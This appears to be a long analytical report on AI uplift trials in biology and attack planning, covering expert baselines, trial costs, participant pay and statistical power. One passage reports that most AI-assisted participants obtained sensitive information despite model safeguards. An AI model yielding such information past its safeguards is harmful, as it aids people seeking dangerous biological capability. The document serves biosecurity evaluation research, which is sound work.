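| ABC-Bench, DNA design task | 77.8% | Novices, internet only | 16.7% |
| Long-Form Virology | 53.4% | Novices, internet only | 58.2% |

Long-Form Virology was the only one of the eight sets where AI didn't help. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave everyone the key scientific paper at the start, which left less for the AI to find. The small gap could also be due to chance, since only about 15 people were split between the two conditions.

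The low percentages on the first three tests come partly from strict scoring. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a participant must pick out exactly the true ones. Suppose there are five statements and a person judges each one independently. Someone who is right about each statement 74 percent of the time will then get the whole question right 22 percent of the time, as the virology experts did. To get their scores, the novices with AI would need to be right about each statement 77 percent of the time, and those without it 55 percent, when guessing would give 50. On this reading, AI took novices from near-guessing to roughly the experts' level, and the difference between 77 and 74 percent is weak evidence that they did better than the experts.

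### Who counted as a novice?

Zhang and colleagues defined novices as people with little or no experience conducting complex biological experiments, and relied on participants to describe their own backgrounds. Unlike Active Site, they set no precise limit on laboratory experience.

The ten included people with degrees in English, film, communications and creative writing. Two had studied computing, and one was taking a master's degree in psychology with a concentration in neuroscience. All had at least some college education, and three already had a master's degree. These backgrounds don't make them biologists, but they were used to reading difficult text. At least one had probably worked in a laboratory, since a participant's note on a LAB-Bench question mentions relying on "past wet lab work".

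The participants' experience with AI matters more. Some in both groups had already tested language models or practised writing prompts for them, and Zhang and colleagues say participants ranged up to "expert red teamers". Most of the ten were in-person staff, and the acknowledgements thank Scale's own red team. People who test chatbots for a living are novices only in biology, so an English graduate who had never used a chatbot might have gained much less.

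The study also reports that 89.6 percent of participants with AI had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. It counted those whose notes did not mention such difficulty, but the instructions for the notes did not ask about safeguards. It also seems to have counted some people more than once, because 89.6 percent fits 69 out of 77 and only 57 people took part in the whole study. Even if the figure is roughly right, it describes a group with unusual practice at questioning models.

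### What can many answers from ten people show?

Zhang and colleagues list two participants for most written questions and one for each question in Humanity's Last Exam. That makes 394 answers, about 39 per person, or twice as many if they counted each condition separately. So many answers give a fairly precise picture of how these ten people did with and without AI. (How much precision repeated measurements add in general is a matter for the discussion of sample size.)

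These results are much weaker evidence about other people. In a hypothetical example, AI raises the average person's score by 20 points, but the true gain varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average gain of ten randomly chosen people would typically differ from the population's average by about 3 points, and a 95 percent interval would extend about 7 points either way. Asking each person a thousand questions wouldn't narrow the interval any further, because the remaining uncertainty comes from which ten people took part. Treating every answer as if it came from a different person would make the interval too narrow.

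And these ten were not randomly chosen. More answers can't correct for that.

Ten people are still enough to show that AI can help. If AI were as likely to lower a person's score as to raise it, the chance of all ten improving would be 1 in 1,024. A consistent gain across all ten would be strong evidence that people like them benefit, and the gaps in the table are large enough that it seems unlikely participants would have guessed the answers without AI. But ten people are too few to show who benefits most, because education, reading ability and practice with chatbots all vary together in a group this small, and one or two people could create or hide a pattern.

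### The expert baseline

Experts who took the multiple-choice tests had not seen the questions before. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use anything except language models and colleagues. The novices had up to 90 minutes, three to six times as long.

The extra time probably helped the novices with AI, whose scores rose on most of the tests as they worked. The scores of novices without AI hardly changed, and one of them complained that the available sources were far too complex to understand. Experts can read and use technical papers, so another hour with only a search engine might help them much more than it would help a novice.

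Zhang and colleagues do not say how many experts took each test, how they were recruited or what qualifications they had. For the Virology Capabilities Test, they mention only that the experts in the original study were virologists. McCaslin and colleagues proposed a reporting standard under which AI companies should give the number of experts, their field and qualifications, and how the testers recruited and motivated them, even when another group collected the data. They warn that poorly motivated or poorly equipped experts produce an artificially low baseline, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is.

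Nobody can calculate a proper margin of error for these comparisons without the number of experts, but the novices' results allow a rough estimate. Novices with AI gave 60 or 120 answers on the Virology Capabilities Test, depending on how one reads the counts. The standard error of their 27.7 percent score is then about 6 or 4 points, and they led the experts by 5.5. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test they led by about 10 points, with a standard error of about 8 or 5.5. Neither lead reaches two standard errors, even if the experts' scores were exact. The same is true of the experts' lead on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test. It is therefore safer to say that novices with AI were about level with the experts under these conditions than to say they were better.

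Scale Labs, the company's research arm, goes further in its own summary, suggesting that an LLM can sometimes approximate years of biology study in hours. Matching someone's score on questions that list the possible answers is a much narrower achievement, because a trained biologist also has to decide which questions to ask.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) has a better documented expert baseline. Liu and colleagues recruited biologists with a PhD or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of laboratory work in molecular biology and at least two years of Python, and checked their CVs. Between 9 and 13 experts completed each task, with a limit of five hours per task, the same as for Zhang's novices. To enforce the ban on AI, Liu and colleagues used screenshots from the freelance platform Upwork and compared the experts' answers with model-written ones.

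On the DNA design task, the experts averaged 33 percent and the novices with AI averaged 78 percent. On another task, which has no published method to follow, the experts averaged 22 percent and both groups of novices scored zero. If the two studies used the same version of each task, novices with AI did much better than experts on the first task and much worse on the second. An average over the whole benchmark would not show this difference.

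Even on these tasks, the experts may have scored below their ability. Liu and colleagues think the experts were held back because every task was framed as a coding problem, whereas a biologist would normally use a dedicated design tool or work by hand. Several experts lost marks through programming errors. Early feedback might also have led them to spend more time checking their answers. The novices on these tasks were chosen for their Python skills, so the trial compares programmers using AI with biologists who can program, on work that rewards programming. Liu and colleagues add that there is no agreement on who counts as an expert, and that other kinds of expert would score differently.

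### What would a fair comparison look like?

If a trial is meant to test whether a beginner with AI can match a trained person, it makes sense to ban the experts from using AI. But both groups should answer the same questions, with the same time limit, the same access to ordinary tools and the same reward for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues recorded each beginner's best guess after 30 minutes, and comparing those guesses with the experts' final answers would remove most of the beginners' advantage in time.

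Barring experts from using AI makes less sense for judging who poses the greater risk today, since a malicious expert can use a chatbot too. Judging that risk calls for four groups, with experts and novices each working with and without AI, as in OpenAI's GPT-4o trial. Comparing them would show whether AI narrows the gap between experts and novices or improves the performance of both, which Zhang's study can't show because none of its experts had AI.

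Even if the novices clearly beat the experts, the result would apply only to knowledge and planning. *From Protocol to Pipette*, a March 2026 commentary, considers Zhang's results together with Hong and colleagues' and concludes that the intellectual obstacles to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. It proposes testing a combination that neither trial covered, in which a novice plans an experiment with AI and trained staff or laboratory robots carry it out. Such a trial would need two kinds of participant, and the skill of those carrying out the experiment could matter as much as the AI model.

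### When the model does better alone

On most of the tests with available data, the best model alone outscored the people using AI. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the model scored 49 percent and the participants scored 25 percent. Participants could search the web, consult several models and take up to an hour and a half, but they would have done better by submitting one good model's first answer. They couldn't have known in advance which model was best, so the comparison is slightly unfair to them, but a 24-point gap is too large for that alone to explain.

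Humanity's Last Exam looks like an exception, because assisted novices scored higher than the best model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended questions. But the novices may have led because some participants found the exam's questions posted in full online, which prompted the researchers to end that part of the study early. That part also had only 18 questions, and the lead amounts to little more than one of them.

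Participants did worse than the AI models they were using, perhaps partly because those who knew no virology rejected correct answers when checking them. In their notes, 83 percent of participants with AI described checking its output, and about half were unsure which model to believe when answers differed. Zhang and colleagues found that those who deferred to the models more tended to score better. Participants were also poor judges of when they were right. When people with AI said they were 100 percent confident, they scored about 45 percent on average.

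A larger trial, with 1,298 members of the British public, tested whether AI helps people diagnose themselves. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found that models which do well on medical benchmarks were of little help, and that people were better off with online searches or their own judgement. According to Nature Asia (2026), in 30 conversations examined more closely, users often gave the model incomplete or wrong information, and the models were sometimes misleading too.

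Knowing a subject doesn't necessarily enable people to use a model well. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial with 50 doctors, found no significant benefit from access to a model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with the model scored 76 percent and those without it 74, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. That model was older, and doctors may have learned to use models better since, but the participants were trained and working in their own field.

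These results show that an uplift trial partly measures how well its participants use AI. Running the model alone on the same tasks, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, is a cheap way to see how much of its ability participants left unused. If the model scores 49 percent alone and people using it score 25 percent, training participants better could raise the measured uplift a great deal without any change to the model. This comparison works best when participants only have to submit an answer. When they have to act on the model's advice, copying it is not enough, and the result also depends on their own ability.

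## What does a trial cost, and what are participants paid?

Organisations that run human uplift trials rarely publish their costs. The Active Site laboratory trial is an exception. It cost $1.9 million, according to Luca Righetti's account for METR, or about $12,400 for each of the 153 participants. Hong and colleagues report that participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, so the trial cost about $84 for each hour a participant spent in the laboratory. This covers all costs, including staff and equipment, and participants received only part of it.

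Righetti considers the price reasonable. He estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test, one of the written tests that Scale AI used, cost $0.4 million and that LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million. The trial cost almost five times as much as the first and about two thirds as much as the second. This comparison favors the trial, because developers can rerun a benchmark on every new model. Righetti replies that models now beat experts on most benchmarks within months, after which a high score no longer helps rule out a risk. But a benchmark that models have beaten can still be useful for testing people, as Scale AI's study showed.

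### How much time participants give

RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic have published no budgets for their trials. The time participants spent gives a rough idea of the trials' relative size.

| Trial | People | Time per person | Total hours | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, attack planning | 45 | Up to 80 hours | Up to 3,600 | None |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 100 | About 3 hours | About 310 | None |
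| Anthropic, planning with Opus 4 or Sonnet 4 | At most 30 | Up to 2 days | Up to 480 | None |
| Anthropic, protocol with Opus 4.5 | 21 | Up to 16 hours | Up to 336 | None |
| Active Site, laboratory | 153 | About 148 hours | About 22,600 | $1.9 million |

The total for Anthropic's planning trial assumes eight-hour days. Active Site's participants worked at least six times as many hours as RAND's and more than 70 times as many as OpenAI's. But an hour of a PhD biologist's time at a secure site costs much more than an hour of an undergraduate's.

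### Advertised pay

Hong and colleagues mention hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study, but not the amounts. Mercor, a recruitment firm that also supplied contractors to Anthropic, advertised for participants in 2025 on behalf of Panoplia Labs, as Active Site was then called. In the advert, which a job site lists as Mercor's *Chemistry Specialist*, it offered $333.33 for a 20-hour week and $1,000 for finishing. Over the advertised 12 weeks, that comes to $5,000 including the bonus, or about $21 an hour ($17 without the bonus). The trial lasted eight weeks, so the final terms may have been different.

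Mercor also asked for a grade average above 3.5, which would exclude many students. Hong and colleagues don't list this requirement among theirs. If Active Site applied the requirement to many of the applicants, it may help explain why participants did so well on the reasoning test.

Experts earn several times as much. Mercor's *Biology PhD (Virus Trial)* lists $100 an hour plus performance incentives for a trial in which half the participants would have an AI assistant. Applicants needed a PhD and at least five years of laboratory work, but could not have significant experience in virology. Mercor's *STEM Uplift Trials ($40/h)* lists $40 an hour for 16 hours over two days, or $640 in total, for science graduates from outside biology who had never worked in a laboratory. Both adverts probably date from 2025. Mercor did not name the AI company behind either study. The first resembles Anthropic's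 virology trials, but that isn't enough to identify the client.

Trials compete with other work that AI companies offer the same people. Biologists could earn $80 to $90 an hour writing difficult problems for language models, according to Mercor's *Biology Expert (PhD)*. Finding biologists also costs money. Mercor offered up to $750 for referring a biologist to the virus trial, compared with $250 for referring a science graduate.

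Active Site's rates have risen since 2025. Its *Summer Humanities Fellow* advert for summer 2026 offers $26.25 an hour plus a bonus of $230 to $2,400. Recruits would spend eight weeks learning laboratory techniques, with or without AI, alongside about 40 others. The organisation offered $30 an hour in two other adverts, Panoplia Laboratories' *Molecular Biology Technician* for early 2026 and Active Site's *Molecular Biology Associate* for that autumn. It isn't clear whether the people hired for those two jobs were trial participants.

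| Advertised work | Who could apply | Hourly pay | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site trial, summer 2025 | Adults; no laboratory experience required | About $17 | $1,000 for finishing |
| STEM uplift trial | Science graduates, not in biology | $40 | None mentioned |
| Virus trial | Biology PhDs | $100 | Performance-based, amount not stated |
| Panoplia, early 2026 | Not stated | $30 | $1,000 for completing the tasks |
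| Active Site, summer 2026 | Students and graduates new to laboratory work | $26.25 | $230 to $2,400 |
| Active Site, autumn 2026 | Not stated | $30 | $2,000 for performance |

At these rates, whether experts are affordable depends largely on a trial's length. Paying 153 PhD biologists $100 an hour for 148 hours each would cost about $2.3 million, more than Active Site's entire budget. Paying 21 of them for 16 hours each, as in Anthropic's trial of Opus 4.5, would cost about $34,000. If Anthropic paid close to that rate, participants' pay can't be why its groups were so small.

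### Where the rest of the money goes

Participants' pay was probably between a quarter and two fifths of the $1.9 million total. This is a rough estimate based on the advert, because Righetti gives no breakdown. At the advertised weekly rate for eight weeks, with a bonus for everyone who attended regularly, pay would have come to about $500,000. If all 153 people had received the full $5,000, it would have been $765,000.

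Staff may have cost about as much. According to Righetti, the trial took four people more than a year of full-time work. If each cost $150,000 a year, including benefits, that would be $600,000. This could be too low, because ten of the paper's twelve authors belong to Active Site. On these assumptions, about $500,000 to $800,000 would remain for the laboratory, supplies and everything else.

Active Site needed a laboratory with enough benches for a morning and an afternoon shift, and separate spaces for the trial's two arms. It gave participants laptops and smartphones, paid for software to block and monitor their internet use, and had DNA samples sequenced within a day so they could try again. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, trained safety officers were present throughout, and both an ethics board and a biosafety committee reviewed the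 plans.

The full cost may have been higher than $1.9 million, because some of the help the trial received may have been free. Hong and colleagues thank a property company, equipment suppliers, recruiters and Scale AI for helping with the trial's operations, and staff at six AI companies for help with its design or operations. Neither they nor Righetti say how much of this help was free.

Written trials don't need a laboratory, but they need specialists to grade the answers. The 100 participants in OpenAI's trial produced about 500 answers, and two specialists read each one. If each reading took 15 minutes, grading took about 250 hours, compared with the 310 hours participants spent on the tasks. Laboratory samples are easier to judge because machines do much of the measuring.

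### Are most of the costs fixed?

Righetti argues that most costs are fixed, because once the participants are in place it is easy to give them another AI model. Active Site did this when GPT-5 came out partway through its trial. But the participants were already using several other models, so nobody can tell how much GPT-5 helped them. Measuring each model's benefit separately would require another arm, with its own participants, benches and supplies.

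At the 2025 rates, a hundred more participants would have cost at least $330,000 in pay, before any extra space or supervision. Hong and colleagues assigned people to arms separately within each shift solely to make sure there would be enough room and workstations, so space was evidently limited already.

OpenAI needed a considerable budget for pay, software and security. It looked for ways to reduce the budget, but most of the expense depended either on security requirements that it would not relax or on the number of participants and their hours. This helps to explain why it stopped at 100 participants.

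The two accounts are compatible because Righetti was writing about adding models and OpenAI about adding people. OpenAI also had to pay for vetting and a secure site. Active Site avoided much of that expense but had to run a laboratory. Participant pay was probably a small part of OpenAI's costs. Even at $100 an hour for the full five hours, paying 100 participants would have cost $50,000.

Righetti thinks skilled staff, especially people who can manage a trial's operations, are harder to find than money. He was encouraging readers to apply for jobs at Active Site, so he had a reason to emphasise hiring. His account is still plausible, because a team has to design and pilot laboratory tasks, get ethics approval, recruit dozens of people and then keep two arms separate for eight weeks, and very few people have done all of that. He expects later trials to take less preparation, though teams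 will still have to find bad advice in hundreds of pages of chat logs.

### What the British government has agreed to pay

Contract notices from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) list several more prices. These are contract values before sales tax, not final spending.

The trial closest to Active Site's is in DSIT's *Human Uplift Studies* (2024). The department agreed to pay Imperial College Projects £210,281, about $270,000 at the time, for a randomised laboratory trial. People with different levels of biology expertise would attempt a task with help from a web search, a language model or a human expert. The comparison with a human expert is unusual, and would show whether a chatbot is as useful as a biologist who answers questions. DSIT did not state how many people would take part. It wanted a short study with a single task, so a price about a seventh of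 Active Site's isn't surprising.

DSIT agreed to pay RAND Europe £692,955 for a series of cyberattack studies between January and October 2025 (DSIT, 2025). Under another contract, DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025), Deloitte is to receive £950,000 for specialist work on chemical and biological tests: writing tasks and scoring guides, finding experts to provide comparison scores, grading answers and supporting uplift studies. Deloitte expected to pass about 9 percent, or £85,500, to subcontractors for laboratory studies. Much of the contract is for automated tests, so the £950,000 can't be counted as the cost of trials with people.

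In August 2025, DSIT (2025) awarded the largest contract, worth £5 million, to Prolific, a company that finds people for online research, to recruit and pay participants for the UK AI Security Institute. The institute planned about 20 uplift studies, averaging 200 people working for about four hours each. If the whole £5 million went to these studies, participants would cost £250,000 per study, or £1,250 per person. The actual participant cost must be lower, because the same contract covers another 20 to 40 studies of AI's effects on people, most with about 1,000 participants. The contract doesn't cover researchers' salaries, task design or grading.

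### Can pay produce an attacker's persistence?

Hourly pay rewards people for turning up, and it worked well for that at Active Site, where attendance was high. But unlike an attacker, who has no hourly wage and cares only about the result, a participant who has failed the same task three times earns as much for a careless fourth attempt as for a careful one.

The simplest remedy would be a large bonus for success, which might not cost much. Only nine people completed Active Site's core tasks, so a prize of $10,000 each would have added $90,000, or about 5 percent, to the cost of the trial. But a prize that hardly anyone wins is a weak incentive for participants who know their chances. With a success rate of 6 percent, it is worth about $600 to the average participant, less than the $1,000 that Mercor advertised just for finishing. Smaller payments for each completed step would probably keep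 more people trying.

McCaslin and colleagues expect that good incentives could dramatically affect performance, but the effect on uplift is unclear. The gap between the arms might widen if motivated participants with AI learned to ask it better questions, or narrow if those without it read more papers and watched more videos. Researchers could find out by offering a large bonus to a random half of each arm, though this would divide an already small sample into four groups.

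Prizes also make cheating more attractive, and participants who know each other or work in the same place may share what they learn. Zhang and colleagues avoided this temptation by paying hourly wages without bonuses to most of the people who did their written tasks. A trial with large prizes would need much closer supervision.

Ethics boards limit payments as well. Reviewers at the University of California, Irvine check that a completion bonus isn't large enough to keep people in a study they would otherwise have left. The University of Nebraska Medical Center requires that payment for research with more than minimal risk reflect only participants' time, at about $25 an hour. These rules don't bind Active Site, which used a commercial ethics board, but they show what reviewers worry about. Active Site told participants they could leave without losing pay for the hours they had worked.

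A success bonus raises a similar concern, because a student who badly needs the money may feel unable to leave. If AI helps, the bonus also pays the AI arm more than the other, for reasons participants can't control. And in a written trial about weapons, a large prize would reward people for finding and assembling dangerous information. Harmless laboratory tasks avoid this last problem, so they are a better place to try large bonuses.

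Active Site's fixed schedule would have limited the effect of even a generous prize. If persistence matters most, money may be better spent on more time than on a bigger bonus. Another eight weeks for all 153 participants would have cost about $400,000 in pay at the advertised rate, plus the cost of running the laboratory, and would have given them time to recover from early mistakes.

### Who pays, and how often trials should run

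The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation helped to fund the Active Site trial. Los Alamos National Laboratory paid for its pilot from its own research fund, and OpenAI supplied the models. Anthropic and OpenAI commissioned trials of their own models.

Righetti suggests that companies pool their contributions, or that government AI safety institutes run the trials. Pooling makes sense when participants can use several companies' models, since every company learns from the result and none has much reason to pay for it alone. It also makes it harder for one company to suppress a result it dislikes. But the industry would still be paying for tests of its own products. At Active Site, a ten-member advisory board assessed the risks of publishing the results and authorised publication. Two of its members represented funders, though there is no sign that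 they interfered. A contract guaranteeing publication of everything except dangerous details would give readers a better reason for confidence.

Righetti would like to see large trials about twice a year, and more often later. Companies usually release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it, which leaves too little time for an eight-week trial. Four new leading models came out while Active Site's trial was running. He therefore proposes that companies keep using benchmarks for each release and use the trials to check whether the benchmarks are still a good guide to what people can do.

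At the 2025 price, two trials a year would cost $3.8 million, or about $630,000 per company if split equally between the six AI companies whose staff helped with the first trial. The timetable is a greater obstacle than the price. The first trial took more than a year to set up and run, and its results appeared six months after the last session. To produce results twice a year, Active Site would need a second team or much faster preparation and analysis.

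Righetti also mentions a continuous trial, in which new participants join as new models appear. The organisers would have to keep recruiting for the control arm too, because search engines and people's familiarity with AI change. A permanent laboratory and staff would avoid the cost of starting again for each trial, but each model would have few participants.

His plan depends on companies being able to correct a mistake after release. If a trial shows that a model helps attackers more than expected, a company that runs the model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards. A company can't do that once people have downloaded the model, so trial results that arrive six months later would be too late.

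## How small an effect can these samples detect?

Most human uplift trials have been too small to detect anything but a large benefit from AI. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 uplift studies with their interviewees. The median study had 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. The smallest effect a trial can detect also depends on how much participants' scores vary and how sure the researchers want to be.

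### The formula

The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true effect that a trial would detect with a chosen power. For a comparison of two average scores, it is:

minimum detectable effect = (z for significance + z for power) × standard deviation × √(2/n)

Here n is the number of people in each arm. The first z is how many standard errors above zero a result must be to count as significant, which is 1.645 for a one-sided test at 5 percent. If the true effect were exactly that large, half of all trials would fall short of significance by chance. The second z adds a margin that reduces that risk, and is 0.84 for 80 percent power and 1.28 for 90 percent.

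With 25 people in each arm, the smallest effect a trial can detect with 80 percent power is 2.49 × √(2/25), or about 0.7 standard deviations. An effect of that size would lift the average participant above 76 percent of the control arm. With 75 people in each arm, the smallest detectable effect is 0.4 standard deviations. With 5, it is 1.6, enough to lift the average participant above 94 percent of the control arm. Because of the square root, halving the detectable effect takes four times as many people.

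The formula assumes that researchers know the standard deviation. In a very small trial they have to estimate it from a handful of scores, so the effect must be somewhat larger. The table gives both figures, in standard deviations. (For unequal arms, √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) replaces √(2/n).)

| Trial | People in the two arms | By the formula | Corrected for small samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, chemistry with Mythos 5 | 7 and 3 | 1.72 | 1.88 |
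| Los Alamos, laboratory | 5 and 5 | 1.57 | 1.73 |
| Anthropic, protocol with Opus 4.6 | 10 and 6 | 1.28 | 1.35 |
| Anthropic, protocol with Mythos Preview | 12 and 6 | 1.24 | 1.30 |
| Anthropic, planning with Opus 4 | 8 to 10 each | 1.11 to 1.24 | 1.16 to 1.31 |
| Anthropic, protocol with Opus 4.5 | 10 and 11 | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4, experts or students | 25 and 25 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Median study in the interviews | 55 and 55 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
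| Active Site, laboratory | 77 and 76 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

These figures apply to outcomes that graders score on a scale. The main results at Los Alamos and Active Site were pass or fail, and trials with pass-or-fail outcomes usually require more people.

The experts in OpenAI's trial gained 0.88 points out of ten in accuracy, which was probably significant as a single test but not after correction for multiple comparisons. If so, the standard error was between about 0.27 and 0.52, and the smallest gain the trial could reliably detect was between 0.7 and 1.3 points. In standard deviations, correcting for 50 comparisons raises the detectable effect from 0.7 to 1.1.

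A stricter significance threshold requires a larger sample. When the likely effect is unknown, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. To detect that with 80 percent power, a two-sided test at the paper's recommended threshold of 0.005 needs roughly 170 to 300 people in each arm. A one-sided test at 0.05 needs 77 to 137.

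Comparing how much two kinds of participant gain takes about four times the sample, according to the guidelines, because the estimate is a difference between two differences, each based on half the people. Most claims that AI helps one group more than another rest on samples much too small to test them. With 25 people in each of OpenAI's four groups, experts would have had to gain one standard deviation more than students for the trial to detect the difference reliably.

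Small trials also exaggerate the effects they find. With 25 people in each arm, an observed difference must be at least 0.47 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect is 0.3, every significant result in AI's favour will overstate it by more than half.

### RAND's one-point limit

RAND published enough figures to calculate its trial's detectable effect in points. The cells with AI scored 0.22 points lower than the others, and Mouton and colleagues give a *t*-value of −0.49. A *t*-value is the difference divided by its standard error, so the standard error was 0.22 / 0.49, or 0.45 points. Multiplying by 2.49 gives 1.1 points, and allowing for the small number of cells raises this to about 1.2 points on the nine-point scale, the smallest improvement in plans that the trial could reliably detect.

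Mouton and colleagues put the smallest detectable effect at about 1.0 point. That seems to be the smallest observed difference that would have been significant in a two-sided test. If the true effect were exactly one point, the result would have been significant only about half the time.

They also estimated that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. That estimate looks too low. Ten times as many cells would cut the standard error to 0.14, and even a one-sided test would then detect a true difference of 0.22 slightly less than half the time. For 80 percent power, RAND would have needed about 26 times as many cells, or more than 900 people.

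A trial can also detect smaller effects if its results vary less. Halving the standard deviation helps as much as quadrupling the sample, which is a good reason for RAND's proposals to make teams more uniform and give them the same background information. But we would learn less from uniform teams about how other kinds of attackers would do.

### Active Site's plan

For a pass-or-fail endpoint, the number of people needed depends on the success rates. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two arms, then approximately:

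people per arm = (z for significance + z for power)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Hong and colleagues planned for 18.8 percent of the control arm and 40.4 percent of the AI arm to complete all three core tasks. With 90 percent power and a one-sided 5 percent threshold, the formula gives 72 people per arm, and a slightly more exact version gives their figure of 75. They aimed to enrol 160 people to allow for dropouts. The extra enrolment could only partly make up for dropouts, because the main analysis counted people who left as failures. If a sixth of each arm leaves, the planned gap of 21.6 percentage points shrinks to 18.

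The planned rates came from pilot simulations of each task.

| Task | Planned, internet only | Planned, with AI | Actual, internet only | Actual, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If success at one task were unrelated to success at another, the control group's planned success rates would multiply to 13 percent. The team raised this to 18.8 percent by assuming that people who were good at cell culture would tend to be good at virus production too.

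The sample-size calculation assumed nearly the right success rate for cell culture without AI, although Hong and colleagues write that beginners did much better at this task than anticipated. In the other two tasks, the control arm's success rates were less than a third of those assumed. The team had also expected AI to help most with cloning, but the AI arm did slightly worse than the control arm on that task.

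As a result, the trial had far less power than planned. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with the control arm's actual success rate of 6.6 percent, it had about a 36 percent chance of detecting an *odds ratio* of 2 and a 73 percent chance of detecting one of 3. An odds ratio is one arm's odds of success (successes divided by failures) divided by the other's. Here, an odds ratio of 2 means a success rate of about 12 percent, and 3 means about 17 percent. Power may have been a little lower than calculated, because so few people finished that the team switched to Fisher's exact test, which is more conservative than the test it had registered.

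The trial had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if AI at least tripled the success rate, from 6.6 to about 20 percent. Detecting a doubling, to 13.2 percent, with the same probability would take about 250 people in each arm, more than three times the actual sample. The larger trial would cost about $6 million at the same average cost per participant.

The base rate matters so much because a trial with few successes provides little information. The next table shows how many people a trial needs to detect a doubling of the success rate with 80 percent power.

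| Success without AI | Success with AI | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | about 1,800 |
| 5% | 10% | 340 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 250 |
| 10% | 20% | 155 |
| 20% | 40% | 62 |

Making the task easier therefore saves a lot of money, but success at an easier task is weaker evidence about a real attack. Giving participants more time also raises the base rate and makes the trial more like a determined attacker's effort, but each participant then costs more.

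### Why the pilots and forecasts misled

Hong and colleagues say that both pilot tests and expert advice had made the procedures seem easier for beginners than they were. Even well-run small pilots estimate success rates imprecisely. If five of ten people succeed, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19 to 81 percent. Errors also multiply when the endpoint requires several tasks. If each of three success rates is overestimated by a third, their product is more than twice what it should be.

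Some problems appeared only after the trial began. On the second day, the team relaxed the standard for moving on from the pipetting warm-up because too few people were passing. After the last session, but before the analysts knew who had used AI, the team lowered the pass mark for virus production because the materials supplied made the original mark unrealistic.

The forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute were also too optimistic. If their median forecasts of 12 percent success without AI and 27 percent with it had been right, Active Site would have needed about 115 people per arm for 90 percent power, and its actual sample would have had about 76 percent power. With the superforecasters' medians of 8 and 16 percent, which were much closer to the truth, power would have been below 50 percent. With the virologists' 30 and 40 percent, power would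 have been lower still, because a high success rate without AI doesn't help power much if AI adds little to it.

These forecasts came too late to affect the design, because Active Site approached the institute in August 2025, the trial's last month. Asking forecasters before recruitment would be a cheap check on a pilot, especially if the team then plans around the most pessimistic group's forecast. Hong and colleagues recommend larger pilots or longer trials. Starting participants in batches would also help. Active Site assigned all 153 people at once. With batches, it could have checked the first batch's overall success rate, without separating the arms, and recruited more people if the rate was low.

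### Learning more from the same people

A trial can need fewer people if it counts the intermediate steps each person completes, not just who finishes. Suppose progress through a laboratory task follows a bell curve, and only the top 6.6 percent finish. To double that share, AI would have to move the whole curve by 0.39 standard deviations. A trial that measured everyone's progress could detect this shift with about 80 people per arm, while one that counted only finishers would need 250.

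Active Site preregistered one milestone for each task. The AI arm did better on every milestone except virus production, where it did slightly worse. But the milestones came late in each task, so they could not distinguish people who had made a good start from people who had barely begun. This is why the team later divided the tasks into 22 steps.

The analysis of those steps assumes that AI multiplies the odds of getting further by the same factor at every stage. The cloning results don't fit this assumption well, because more people in the AI arm reached the early steps but fewer finished. A chatbot may help people start, which this analysis counts as progress, but that adds no danger if they then fail. Researchers who want to use steps as a main endpoint should choose them beforehand and check that reaching them predicts success.

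**Testing each person twice.** In a *crossover* design, each participant works both with and without AI, so differences in ability between people largely cancel out. The benefit depends on how strongly a person's two scores correlate. With a correlation of 0.5, a crossover trial of 50 people can detect an effect as small as 0.35 standard deviations, half the smallest effect detectable with the same people split into two arms of 25.

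In a crossover trial, participants keep what they learn in the first half. Crossovers therefore work better for short written tasks of equal difficulty, with half the participants starting in each condition, than for an eight-week course in laboratory skills.

Amazon's trial, by Gupta and colleagues, combined the two designs. One group planned an attack without a model on the first day and revised the plan with one on the second. Two other groups took part only on the first day, one with the model and one without. The researchers could therefore count the first group's day-one plans as extra control data. If the groups were equal in size, this would reduce the standard error of the main comparison by about 13 percent without additional participants.

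The crossover group's second day measured how much a model helps people improve an existing plan, but no group revised its plans without the model for comparison. Most people can improve a plan by working on it for another day, so the measured gain includes the benefit of extra time. Giving some of the control group a second day with only a search engine would have separated the model's effect from that of the extra time.

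Giving each person more tasks evens out luck on any single task, but each added task helps less than the one before. If n people each do m tasks and ρ is the correlation between one person's scores on different tasks, their results are about as precise as those of nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) people doing one task each. With a correlation of 0.3, 25 people doing OpenAI's five tasks would be equivalent to about 57 people doing one task each. With a correlation of 0.2, ten people doing 39 tasks each would be equivalent to about 45, and adding more tasks could never raise that above 50.

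When the same people work both with and without AI, as in Scale AI's written study, the smallest detectable effect depends instead on how much AI's benefit varies from person to person.

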